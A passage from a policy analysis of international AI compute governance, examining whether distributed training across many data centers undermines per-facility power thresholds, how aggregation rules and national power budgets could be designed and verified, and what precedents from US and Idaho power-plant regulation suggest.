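The evidence on the quality of models trained this way is mixed. Epoch AI cites experiments from 2025 in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training computing by a factor of 1.5. If the penalty keeps growing at the same rate, getting the same result as a single site would take about 2.5 times as much computing on 100 sites and six times as much on 10,000. A country that used DiLoCo to link 100 sites of 100 MW each would then get the results of one 4 GW site instead of one 10 GW site, which is still 40 times the effective computing of any of its sites alone.

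Douillard, Rush and colleagues found a much smaller penalty. They trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, once with ordinary data parallelism and once with Decoupled DiLoCo on eight groups of chips. At 9 billion parameters, the DiLoCo model averaged 68.0% on text tests and 55.3% on image tests, compared with 67.8% and 56.2% for the ordinary model. At 5 billion parameters, the DiLoCo model scored two points lower on image tests. The researchers say DiLoCo compares better with ordinary training as models grow and train for longer, which would favor its use in large runs.

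When training was split among 16 groups instead of 8, the quality of a 2-billion-parameter model fell slightly. The researchers expect this loss to shrink with larger models and longer training, but a strict power threshold for each site could require a hundred sites or more. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes DiLoCo's exchange as "bandwidth-heavy and brittle to stragglers" (slow machines). It proposes an approximate exchange that lets sites keep computing, tested on models of up to about a billion parameters.

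Reinforcement learning avoids much of this difficulty because the sites that generate attempts at tasks can use a model that is a few updates old instead of waiting for each new version. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a training run by the startup Prime Intellect, in which more than 800 machines generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. These machines did four times as much computing as those that updated the model.

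### What developers have demonstrated

The table compares multi-site training runs and tests with Grok 4's training run, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated the figures for Gemini 2.5 and also describes the Nvidia test.

| Run or test | Location of the chips | Parameters | Computing (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, Google | probably 2 to 4 nearby buildings | – | 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ | a tenth to about equal |
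| Nvidia test, May 2025 | two data centers 1,000 km apart | 340 billion | – | – |
| Decoupled DiLoCo test, Google, 2026 | four US regions | 12 billion | – | – |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | about 17 participants at a time, over the internet | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | a thousandth |
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | up to 14 participants at a time, over the internet | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | an eight-thousandth |

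Gemini 2.5 is the only run in the table near the scale of Grok 4, and the buildings used to train it were probably close together. Epoch AI thinks they may have been on one campus in New Albany, Ohio, and estimates that the whole cluster drew between 20 and 200 MW. The run is evidence that data parallelism across buildings works for a leading commercial model. It is weaker evidence for training over long distances, where links are more expensive and more likely to fail.

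Microsoft plans to go further and build a network "to enable large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions", according to a statement quoted by Epoch AI. Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service. Its Wisconsin site, part of this plan, is meant to use several gigawatts. In December 2025 Epoch AI wrote that Microsoft, Google and other large companies were already building gigawatt-scale data centers with links between them. The companies are doing this without any legal limit on the size of a site, so they already have reasons to develop the technology without a treaty that imposes one.

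Covenant-72B was trained without dedicated links between sites. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe its training run as the largest so far by participants cooperating over the internet. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain-based system checked and rewarded each contribution. At least 70 participants took part over the course of the run.

The participants trained separately for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. The researchers compressed the updates by a factor of more than 146 to send them over ordinary internet connections. Each exchange had taken more than 8 minutes in INTELLECT-1, which trained a model about a seventh of the size.

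Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size from Meta in 2023. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. LLaMA-2-70B had trained on almost twice as much text, but Lidin and colleagues caution that the models also differed in their data and training methods. The results suggest that heavy compression and infrequent exchanges did not ruin the model, but they don't show that the method can produce a leading model, because LLaMA-2-70B was already old by 2026.

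Covenant-72B was also tiny by the standards of a megawatt rule. A 100 MW site with GB200 hardware could do the same amount of computing in a little over two hours. But the run used nearly half of the 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow for any training run under one of the strictest treaty proposals.

### Why volunteers are unlikely to reach the frontier

Epoch AI thinks training at the scale of today's largest runs is technically feasible over the internet, but doubts the groups attempting it will gather enough chips this decade. The largest active network it found in late 2025 was Covenant AI's, which had about 1/300 the training speed of the largest data centers.

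The computing used in these networks' largest training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used in the largest runs overall has recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the networks would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

To judge whether that growth could last, Epoch AI considered two precedents. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research, was fast enough at its peak for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, a twenty-fifth the size of Grok 4's. The Bitcoin network is much larger, with about $30 billion of equipment. The same money could buy about a gigawatt of AI hardware, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that the present training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and that their rapid growth could continue for three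 to six years.

Epoch AI considers the technical problems solvable but doubts that many small owners will contribute enough chips. That doubt offers little reassurance about governments and large companies, which already own the chips and can pay for fast links. A country that split its hardware across sites to comply with a per-facility threshold would face only the technical problems.

Using a simulation, Rahman (2026) similarly finds in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that splitting a run among small sites makes it more expensive but doesn't necessarily keep it under the limits in current treaty proposals.

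### Why companies still prefer large campuses

Epoch AI gives other reasons why companies still build enormous sites even though splitting a run costs so little. Long-distance links can fail and interrupt a run. Engineers have to schedule work across sites and save copies of the model in a way that keeps the sites consistent. Each site needs its own permits and skilled workers, and the fiber may need permission from every state it crosses. These problems don't prevent a company from splitting a run, but together they make a single campus more attractive as long as enough power is available there.

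Reliability could be a reason to split training once a cluster becomes very large. In ordinary training all the chips work in step, so a single failure can halt the whole run. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a cluster of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. A conventional run spent only 40% of its time on useful work, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. A run using Decoupled DiLoCo with 16 separate groups spent 86%. The failure rate was an assumption, and the physical experiments used only about a thousand chips. Still, Epoch AI's 10 GW cluster would have 3.7 million chips, so its owner might want to divide the training into independent groups even on a single campus.

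Electricity is the stronger reason to build several sites. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect 200 MW or more to the American grid take more than 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build power lines for one very large customer that might go bankrupt, and prefer smaller contracts in different regions. The highest-capacity power lines in the United States carry only 6 or 7 GW over long distances. China has lines that carry more than 10 GW, so a very large site is easier to supply there.

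There may also be plenty of power for smaller sites. A 2025 study cited by Epoch AI found that the American grid could supply another 76 GW to data centers if they used less power for about 22 hours a year. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can, up to about a gigawatt, and to spread clusters of more than 10 GW over several sites, each using a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

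A threshold of 100 MW would force companies to use sites below that size. A 10 GW cluster would need a hundred sites, each with its own land, permits and staff, and the extra work could delay its completion considerably. But every site would be too small to be in the group of grid connection requests that takes more than 55 months. If grid connections are what delays new data centers most, a company might finish a hundred small sites sooner than one large campus.

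## When several sites should count as one

A government that banned data centers above 100 MW could respond to split training runs by counting the linked sites as one facility. A legal test that does this is an *aggregation rule*. It sorts a country's sites into groups and applies the threshold to each group:

combined power of the sites in a group ≤ T, for every group

If every site is its own group, the rule is the per-facility threshold defined earlier. If all the country's sites form one group, the rule is a national power budget with B equal to T. The rules a government might actually write fall between these extremes. They differ in which sites they group together and what an inspector would have to find out.

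### Three hard cases

Three invented examples show how much the choice of test matters under a 100 MW ban.

- **Two leased buildings.** An AI company rents two 80 MW buildings, 2 km apart, from different landlords.
- **A cloud region.** A cloud company owns five 60 MW data centers around one city, each at least 20 km from the next. Fast fiber connects them permanently, and thousands of customers rent the chips by the hour.
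- **A temporary network.** A developer hires ten 50 MW sites from ten owners in different parts of the country, links them for a three-month training run, and then gives them up.

| Test | Two leased buildings (160 MW) | Cloud region (300 MW) | Temporary network (500 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fence or grid connection | separate, unless they share a connection | separate | separate |
| Within 1 mile (1.6 km) | separate | separate | separate |
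| Within 10 miles (16 km) | one facility | separate | separate |
| Same owner | separate | one facility | separate |
| Same tenant | one facility | separate, unless one customer rents most of it | one facility for three months |
| Fast network link | one facility, if linked | one facility | one facility for three months |
| Shared training run | one facility while they train one model | separate, unless a customer trains across it | one facility for three months |

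Only the network test is likely to count the sites as one in all three cases, and it would do so for the cloud region even if no customer ever trained a model across its sites.

### Fences, meters and distance

An inspector can easily check a fence, a property record or a grid connection, but an operator can change them almost as easily. A company could divide a campus into two properties and order a grid connection for each.

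The EU's Emissions Trading System, which requires large emitters of carbon dioxide to hold permits, deals with a simple version of this problem. It covers sites whose fuel-burning units have a combined thermal input above 20 MW, not counting units below 3 MW. A factory therefore can't avoid the rule by replacing one 30 MW boiler with three of 10 MW. But the system doesn't combine the capacity of two factories in different towns, even if they have the same owner.

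US electricity regulators have had to decide when separate sites count as one. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA) makes utilities buy electricity from small renewable plants. A plant qualifies only if it and any others "located at the same site" have a combined capacity of no more than 80 MW, and Congress left the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to define a site. In 1980 FERC decided that plants share a site if they use the same energy source, have the same or affiliated owners, and are within a mile of each other. It later treated plants more than a mile apart as automatically separate, according to the law firm Stoel Rives' *FERC Confirms That Its "One-Mile" Rule is a Safe Harbor*. A developer could therefore build a second plant just over a mile from the first and have its capacity counted separately.

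It is unclear how often developers spaced plants to get around the rule. FERC's *Qualifying Facility Rates and Requirements* (2020), also known as Order 872, records that several parties accused developers of doing so. Others said there was no evidence of it, and the developer sPower questioned how a company that obeyed a clear rule could be evading it. FERC concluded that evasion "may not be an everyday occurrence" but was likely enough to justify changing the rule.

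Since the end of 2020, FERC has always treated plants with the same energy source and affiliated owners as one site if they are within one mile of each other, and as separate sites if they are ten miles or more apart. At distances in between, FERC presumes that they are separate, but a challenger can try to prove otherwise. The evidence can include shared control systems, permits, land leases, transformers, grid connections and financing, or construction by the same company within 12 months. Generally, no single item decides the case.

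Both distances are somewhat arbitrary. One company objected that the area in which a neighboring plant might count had grown from about 3 square miles to more than 300. FERC conceded that the right distances were debatable, but it wanted fixed ones to limit disputes. Even measuring a mile caused trouble. *An Opportunity for FERC to Clarify the 1-Mile Rule*, by the law firm Akin Gump, notes that FERC had no settled method for wind farms. The current regulation, *Criteria for qualifying small power production facilities* (eCFR), measures between the nearest edges of the two plants' generating equipment. A rule for data centers could measure between the nearest buildings that contain AI chips.

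Distance is a much worse test for data centers than for wind farms. In Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW training run, neighboring sites are more than 200 km apart on average, so each would count as separate under a ten-mile rule.

### Wind farms that split to fit a limit

The best-documented cases of splitting come from Idaho and involve a state limit rather than the federal 80 MW limit. Idaho let wind farms sell power at a standard published price if their output averaged no more than 10 MW over a month. Larger wind farms had to negotiate a price.

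According to the Idaho Supreme Court's decision in *Idaho Power v. Grouse Creek* (2013), the developer Wasatch Wind first considered a 150 MW wind farm, then asked the utility in March 2010 for a price for 60 MW. That August it requested contracts for two projects that would each average under 10 MW, and ten days later it set up a second company to own the second project. Each project ended up with a capacity of 21 MW. The utility asked for their exact locations to make sure they were at least a mile apart.

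The same utility signed contracts on a single day with five companies called Alpha, Bravo, Charlie, Delta and Echo Wind. According to the Idaho Public Utilities Commission's *Order No. 32298* (2011), four of the wind farms had a maximum capacity of 29.9 MW each and the fifth 27.6 MW, for a total of 147 MW. The names, sizes and dates suggest that the five were planned together, but don't prove that they were one project.

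These wind farms could be so large because the limit applied to a monthly average. An AI threshold written the same way would let a 300 MW data center run at full power for ten days a month and still count as 100 MW.

Idaho responded by lowering the limit. From December 14, 2010, wind and solar projects could get the published price only if they were no larger than 100 kW. The state's regulators feared that large projects were "disaggregating into smaller projects" to get a price that didn't reflect the value of their power. They refused both sets of contracts because the utility had signed them after that date, so they didn't have to decide whether the wind farms were really separate. The limit was still in force a decade later (Idaho Public Utilities Commission, *Order No. 34794*, 2020).

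A government could deal with split data centers by lowering the size threshold. If it cut a 100 MW threshold to 1 MW, for example, a 10 GW training run would need 10,000 sites to stay under it. But the lower threshold would also apply to many data centers that pose little danger, and inspectors would have to find and check all of them.

### Owners and tenants

An ownership test can count sites as one however far apart they are. Inspectors would need to check company registers, shareholdings and contracts, and owners can arrange these to avoid the test. NorthWestern, a utility in Montana, told FERC that developers structure their companies so that plants which belong together are not legally affiliated. In its example, one plant owns only 5% of the voting rights in another, but the two share a grid connection request and cables. FERC can treat companies as affiliates if they are unlikely to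 bargain at arm's length, but it has to investigate each case.

Shared equipment and contractors are weak evidence of common ownership. Developers' groups told FERC that separately owned plants often share grid equipment to save money. North Carolina's Department of Justice said a handful of firms operated nearly half of the country's solar plants. Data centers also share substations and contractors, so a rule that relied on such evidence could count competing companies' sites as one.

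A sale can also put separate sites under one owner without anyone building anything. One solar developer warned FERC that unrelated companies often build near each other and later sell to the same buyer. FERC replied that buyers should know the rules. If an AI rule counted all of an owner's sites as one, a company with one 60 MW data center would break a 100 MW limit as soon as it bought another of the same size.

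For AI, the tenant often matters more than the owner, because the tenant decides what the chips do. Under an ownership test, the two leased buildings would count separately because their landlords are unconnected, even though one AI company controls all 160 MW. Similarly, FERC considers users when companies build power plants for their own use. If two nearby plants mainly supply different users, their owner can cite this as evidence that the sites are separate.

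To apply a tenant test, an inspector would have to read leases and cloud contracts, including those of subtenants and resellers. The test is especially hard to apply to a cloud region because each customer's share changes by the hour. The rule would have to state how long a customer must rent chips before the chips count as that customer's, and the cloud company would have to report how much power each large customer's chips use.

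### Network links

For hydroelectric plants, PURPA's rules add a test of physical connection. Two affiliated plants within a mile of each other count as one site only if they also use water from the same reservoir. For data centers that train a model together, the closest equivalent to a shared reservoir is the network between them.

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required reports on computing clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Reaching that speed with GB200 hardware takes about 50 MW. The order counted each data center separately, so two 45 MW sites would both have stayed below the reporting threshold, however fast the link between them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

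Suppose a new rule kept the limit of 100 gigabits per second but applied it to links between sites. It would easily catch Epoch AI's ring, whose links are 60,000 times as fast. Low-communication training is harder to catch. If the sites exchanged updates to the same 72-trillion-parameter model once every 500 steps, at 4 bits per number, each exchange would carry 288 terabits about every 40 minutes:

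288 terabits ÷ 2,400 s = 0.12 terabits per second

That is 120 gigabits per second, barely above the limit. A run the size of Grok 4's would take a hundredth of the computing. If model size grows with the square root of computing, as is usually assumed, the model would be a tenth the size and the run would need only about 12 gigabits per second. Nobody has shown that training works this way with such large models, but a rule meant to last would have to allow for the possibility. Lowering the limit would help only up to a point, because companies also use fast links for backups and ordinary traffic.

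A network rule must also deal with chains. Suppose three 40 MW sites are linked in a row, A to B and B to C. If the rule groups each site only with its direct neighbors, B's group draws 120 MW and breaks the ban, while A's and C's groups each draw 80 MW and comply. If the rule also counts indirect links, all three sites are in breach. But then a cloud company's entire network could count as one facility, because the chain could continue through every fast link in the country. Executive Order 14110 counted indirect connections, but only within a single data center, so the chain could not go far.

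### Shared training runs

The most precise test would count sites together only while they train the same model. It would count the ten sites of the temporary network as one, without combining a cloud region's data centers when they serve unrelated customers. But inspectors who arrived a month after the training run ended would find ten ordinary data centers, so they would need reliable records of past jobs.

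*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses the term "compute structuring" for dividing a training run to avoid oversight. It describes a developer that splits its training into smaller workloads and runs them in parallel with different cloud providers. The paper addresses legal limits on the number of operations in a training run, but the same division would keep each site under a megawatt limit.

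A provider could look for structuring by recording which internet addresses a group of chips exchanges data with, and how much. But each provider sees only its own part of the run, so Kryś and colleagues expect detection to be difficult unless providers share information. Low-communication training also leaves fewer traces. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could vary the interval to hide the pattern.

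Kryś and colleagues suggest responding with a combination of customer identity checks, workload monitoring, and mechanisms built into chips, though they describe the work on all three as preliminary. They are also unsure how likely anyone is to attempt structuring, and refer readers to a paper by Seferis and Fist, who state in their title that detecting it "is likely feasible".

Cloud companies already have much of the information such monitoring would need. Ansari lists chip-hours, network layout, power draw and data traffic among the records they keep for billing and other business purposes. Software using signals like these identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But that result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who try to disguise their work. Accuracy also falls when a run is spread over several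 providers, which is the case an aggregation rule has to catch. And provider records don't cover companies that use their own data centers.

Identity checks would help show that one developer is behind several contracts. They would be less useful against what Kryś and colleagues call *decentralized* training, in which many participants contribute chips and no central organization runs the project, because there would be no single tenant to identify. As of 2025, however, no training network was fully decentralized.

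Scher and Thiergart warn that if governments banned large runs, violators would probably spread them secretly over many sites, perhaps with only about 5,000 chips at each. One of their proposals would physically prevent sites from training together. Chips would work in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text answers to users but could not carry gradients fast enough for training. Inspectors would need to enter the building to check the equipment, but not to see any code. But the chips could no longer take part in any large training run, even a legal one on a single site, so the method is much better suited to data centers that serve users than to those that do research.

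### How close a wide rule comes to a national budget

A wider aggregation rule limits a larger total and requires more records.

| Sites that count together | What T limits | What inspectors must know |
|---|---|---|
| None | one site | the power draw of large sites |
| Same owner, within 10 miles | a local cluster | also the owners and locations of nearby smaller sites |
| Same owner, anywhere | a company's total | every site the company owns and its power draw |
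| All | the country's total | every site in the country and its power draw |

Under a plain 100 MW threshold, inspectors can ignore a 10 MW site once they are sure of its size. If an owner's sites count together, inspectors can't ignore it, because ten such sites reach the limit. The country would need a register of small sites, with their owners and power draw, and someone would have to search for unregistered sites. A national budget needs most of the same records, so a government that prefers a threshold because it is simple to check would lose much of that advantage by adding a broad aggregation rule.

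Even so, a limit on each owner does not cap the country's total, because the rule does not limit the number of owners. Fifty owners with 100 MW each could use 5 GW, and new companies could add more.

An ownership rule would also force negotiators to choose a different threshold. OpenAI used 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, 19 times a 100 MW limit on all its sites combined. If negotiators raised the limit to 2 GW to accommodate such companies, a single 2 GW site would become legal, and it could complete in 100 days a training run 20 times the size of Grok 4's. Negotiators would need separate limits for sites and companies to restrict the size of both.

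A rule based on shared training runs doesn't lead to a budget, because fifty sites that each run their own experiments would still count separately, however much power they used together. But unlike a budget, the rule would require inspectors to know what the chips were doing.

Even a rule that counts all of a company's sites together requires less precise measurement than a national budget. Inspectors need careful measurements only for companies near the limit, and a rough estimate is enough for a company well below it, such as one with 30 MW in total. Under a budget, an error at any site affects the national total. Someone also has to decide how to divide the allowance among companies.

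The law can also reduce the inspectors' work by deciding who has to prove what. FERC lets owners certify their own plants and relies partly on outsiders to object with specific facts and supporting documents. Utilities have a reason to object because they must buy the power, and they can use their contracts and grid records as evidence. Other objectors may fail. In 2012, FERC refused to revoke the status of two Wyoming wind farms, Pioneer Wind Park I and II, in a dispute over whether to count them together. A federal appeals court then held that the landowners challenging the wind farms had no standing to sue, according to ELR's *Northern Laramie Range Alliance v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2013).

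A rival government would have strong reason to object to a suspicious group of data centers, but little access to leases, job records or network plans. A treaty could therefore treat sites with a common owner or tenant as one facility unless the operator proved that they were separate. This would reverse FERC's presumption that power plants more than a mile apart are separate. FERC applies that presumption under a law meant to encourage small power plants, whereas the treaty's negotiators would be trying to restrict large training runs.

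How broadly such a presumption could apply would depend on what crossing the threshold triggered. If it triggered only a report, wrongly joining two sites would mean some unnecessary paperwork for their operators, so the rule could cover every site with a common owner, tenant or fast link. If it triggered a ban, the same mistake could close a lawful data center, so the rule would have to require stronger evidence that the sites were training one model.

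## The bookkeeping a national budget needs

A national power budget counts every site toward the same total, so inspectors don't have to decide which sites belong together. But someone has to produce that total and convince a rival government that it is right.

Let Gᵢ be the power that site *i* takes from the grid, Oᵢ the power it generates for its own use, and aᵢ the share of its power that goes to AI. The budget then requires

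a₁(G₁ + O₁) + a₂(G₂ + O₂) + … + aₙ(Gₙ + Oₙ) ≤ B

where *n* is the number of sites assigned to the country. A treaty would have to state how inspectors find all *n* sites, how they measure each quantity and over what period, and which country a site belongs to.

### From declarations to a national total

A hypothetical country has a budget of 1,000 MW. Its landlords, cloud companies and AI developers declare data centers that together draw an average of 1,000 MW from the grid over a year, so the country seems to comply exactly. The table uses invented numbers to show how that total could change as accountants correct it.

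| Correction | Change (MW) | Total (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Declared grid power | – | 1,000 |
| Remove a building that its landlord and its tenant both declared | −80 | 920 |
| Add sites that nobody declared | +60 | 980 |
| Add gas turbines on two campuses | +200 | 1,180 |
| Remove ordinary computing in mixed buildings | −330 | 850 |
| Add chips that domestic companies rent abroad | +190 | 1,040 |
| Use the highest hour instead of the annual average | +160 | 1,200 |

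The data centers are the same in every row. Whether the country complies depends on which corrections the treaty requires and how well inspectors can make them.

Undeclared sites are the hardest part of the budget to account for. A company could put 5 MW of chips in an old factory that already has a large grid connection, and the utility would see a customer using power around the clock, as a factory might. Baker and colleagues separate accounting for known data centers from ruling out hidden ones, including large collections of chips scattered over many places. Meters help with the first task, but they help with the second only if someone realizes that a particular meter belongs to a data center.

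### Mixed buildings and private power plants

Many buildings contain both AI chips and ordinary servers, and the grid meter measures only their combined draw. Stanford University has this problem on a small scale. It publishes unusually detailed energy data but no separate figure for research computing, although one shared cluster with 1,168 graphics chips draws enough to power about 700 homes (Gupta, 2026, *Stanford's AI energy blind spot*). The international ISO/IEC 30134 standards for data center efficiency don't distinguish AI from other computing either, according to Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) in *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*. The engineering association IEEE is working on a standard that would.

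An operator could meter its AI racks separately, but the treaty would still have to say how much of the power for cooling and other overheads counts toward the national total. A building might draw 60 MW, with 30 MW for AI racks, 10 MW for other servers, and 20 MW for overheads. If only the AI racks count, the building adds 30 MW to the national total. If they also carry three quarters of the overheads, in line with their share of the computing load, it adds 45 MW. Another rule might count the whole building whenever AI makes up more than half of the computing load. That would add 60 MW here and encourage operators to keep AI just under half of the load in as many buildings as they could.

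Negotiators could avoid the problem by setting one budget for all data centers. But a country could then expand AI by switching off ordinary servers, and the budget would cover banks and hospitals that have nothing to do with the agreement.

Power generated on site may never pass through a utility's meter. Tanner and colleagues mention a Pennsylvania campus that Amazon bought, which takes its electricity directly from the Susquehanna nuclear station next door. An account based on utility bills could miss that campus, so inspectors would need meters where power enters the computing halls.

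Adding power contracts to meter readings would create the opposite error, counting some electricity twice. The data center operator Data4 has a 12-year contract for 40 MW from the reactors of EDF, the French state-owned utility. If that electricity reaches Data4 over the public grid, Data4's meter already includes it.

### Landlords, tenants and the period of measurement

Specialist developers build many of the large campuses and lease them to technology companies. Tanner and colleagues say this divided ownership makes it hard to tell who is responsible for the energy demand. Suppose a developer declares a 200 MW campus, and its two tenants declare the 120 MW and 80 MW that they use. Adding these declarations gives 400 MW. If the tenants are cloud companies whose customers also declare their use, the total is 600 MW.

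Electricity can also go uncounted when each party assumes that another has reported it. A treaty could prevent both double counting and omissions by giving every building an identification number and making one party responsible for its meter. Tenants could still declare their shares as a check, provided nobody added them to the total.

The treaty also has to choose between peak, average and annual figures, because a data center's draw varies. Tanner and colleagues describe a trial at an Oracle data center in which software slowed or paused less urgent jobs while the grid was under strain, cutting the site's draw by a quarter for three hours. At a 100 MW site, such a cut would save 75 MWh out of about 876,000 MWh a year, too little to notice in an annual figure, but an inspector who read the meter during those three hours would record 75 MW.

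An annual average is the easiest figure to obtain, because it is just the year's energy use divided by 8,760 hours. But it lets a country draw far more than the budget for months, as long as it draws less later. Counting peaks prevents that, but the sum of the sites' peaks can be much higher than the country's actual peak. If one site draws 100 MW by day and 50 MW by night, and another does the reverse, their peaks add up to 200 MW even though together they always draw 150 MW. Companies can shift work between sites in this way. During the Oracle trial, the software sent some users' requests to data centers in regions where the grid was not under strain. To find the combined peak, inspectors would need readings from every site in the country for the same hour.

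A treaty could instead count rated capacity, the most power that the installed equipment can draw. Inspectors could check it by visiting a site once and returning when the equipment changed. Rated capacity would overstate actual use, because some chips are always idle. In an example by Dean and Larsen, 7% of a company's computing is idle, including spare chips and new racks not yet in service. Negotiators might still want to count idle equipment, because a country could switch it on at short notice.

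### Sites abroad

Chinese companies rent a large amount of AI computing in other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) estimates that they access about a fifth of China's AI computing remotely. In April, using an earlier model, ChinaTalk had estimated more than a third. It estimates that they rent about a third of the chips suitable for training the most advanced models, or the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s. At the conversion rates used earlier, those chips would draw between 1.3 GW (if all were GB200 hardware) and 1.8 GW (if all were H100s).

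A budget could assign such computing by its location, its owner or its user. Three invented cases show the difference.

| Case | By location | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia from a Singaporean company | Malaysia | Singapore | China |
| A Chinese developer rents chips in Virginia from an American company | United States | United States | China |
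| An American developer uses its own data center in Brazil | Brazil | United States | United States |

If only the United States and China sign the agreement, neither budget counts power assigned to Malaysia, Singapore or Brazil. Counting by location is the simplest method, because inspectors can see where a building is, but it lets a country avoid its budget by moving its AI industry abroad. Counting by user closes that loophole but requires checking customers' identities in countries that have not agreed to inspections.

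The US government has begun to require similar checks for chip exports. Under the rule of November 16, 2026, exporters need a license to supply any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing. The rule takes into account a customer's ultimate parent company and also covers intermediaries that knowingly serve Chinese firms. A data center that won't answer questions about its customers is treated as a potential violator. But ChinaTalk notes that the rule does not yet cover data centers inside the United States, so it would not apply to the developer renting in Virginia.

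### How the reporting floor sets the workload

A treaty would probably set a *reporting floor*, a size below which operators do not have to declare or meter a facility, so that offices with only a few AI chips are exempt. The floor largely determines how many sites inspectors have to deal with.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. These figures cover data centers of every kind, and companies have built many more since. Pilz and Heim warned that their estimate for sites above 10 MW was probably too low, because it missed some Chinese facilities and some that businesses run for themselves. Even so, the estimates imply that lowering the floor from 10 MW to 0.1 MW would multiply the number of sites by between 8 and 90.

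| Reporting floor | Data centers above it worldwide, 2023 | Cooling equipment at a site of this size | Sites just below the floor that add up to 3 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | 300 |
| 1 MW | between the other two rows | air-cooled units, as on hospitals and hotels | 3,000 |
| 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | ordinary packaged air conditioning | 30,000 |

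A high floor saves work but makes evasion easier. With a floor of 10 MW, a country could keep 3 GW out of its account by building 300 small sites. With a floor of 0.1 MW, it would need 30,000 sites, which equals the highest estimate of how many data centers above that size existed worldwide in 2023.

Small sites are also harder to find from outside. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and they look out of place on a building small enough to hold 10 MW of AI chips. A site of 0.1 MW fits in a 12-meter shipping container and can use a type of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centers. It detected every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. They caution that the 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis, and that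 intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also think that a state trying to hide its chips might conceal a site several times larger.

A floor exempts existing sites as well as new ones. If the data centers between 0.1 and 10 MW in the 2023 estimates drew an average of 0.5 MW each, they drew 4 to 15 GW in total. Most of that power went to ordinary computing, but the owners could replace their servers with AI chips and remain exempt.

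Negotiators could deduct a fixed amount from each country's budget for all sites below the floor, estimated from inspections of a random sample of small sites. Each country would have a reason to argue that its own deduction should be lower.

A per-facility threshold of 100 MW needs far less of this work. Inspectors would look for sites ten times as large as those the satellite program reliably found.

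### What outsiders can already count

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten cited an Epoch AI catalog that had located facilities containing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million chips, or 78%. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Epoch AI's research page *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 the catalog had grown to 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI updated the database again on November 23. The earlier figure of 15% is a share of chips and the 44% is a share of computing, so comparing them exaggerates the progress if the largest sites have the fastest chips.

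Finding the rest would take much more work than finding the first 44%. The average site in the catalog has about half a percent of the world's AI computing. If the missing sites were equally large, there would be about 110 of them. But Epoch AI began with the largest sites, so the missing ones are probably smaller and far more numerous.

Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to know where it is or how much power it uses, because a company might keep its chips in another country or in a warehouse. A budget that counts by location needs only the country and the power draw, so it doesn't matter that nobody can name the owner of a chip in a known Chinese facility.

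Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace most of the 4.5 million chips too, leaving about a million unaccounted for worldwide. With cooling included, an H100 needs about 1.5 kW and a GB200 chip about 2.7 kW, so a million chips would draw between 1.5 and 2.7 GW. If most of them were in one country, their electricity use could determine whether it stayed within its budget.

Tracking new chips from the factory would make the account easier to maintain. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors followed each new chip into a monitored facility, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. After that, accountants could update the total like an inventory:

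this year's power = last year's power + power of new chips − power of retired chips

Electricity meters would provide a check on the number of chips a country declares. If a country declared 3.7 million GB200 chips, the expected draw would be 10 GW under Epoch AI's conversion, which adds 35% for cooling and other overheads. A metered total of 11 GW could mean that the country had hidden chips, but the declared chips alone would draw that much if overheads were 49%.

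Baker and colleagues suggest a related check inside known data centers. Inspectors would use power readings to estimate how much computing took place and compare that estimate with the jobs the operator declared. They list predicting a given job's power use among the problems researchers still have to solve.

### What electricity statistics can add

Governments already publish estimates of the electricity that data centers use. Tanner and colleagues give a world total of 415 TWh for 2024, which is an average of 47 GW. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts 2025 at 485 TWh:

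485 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 55 GW

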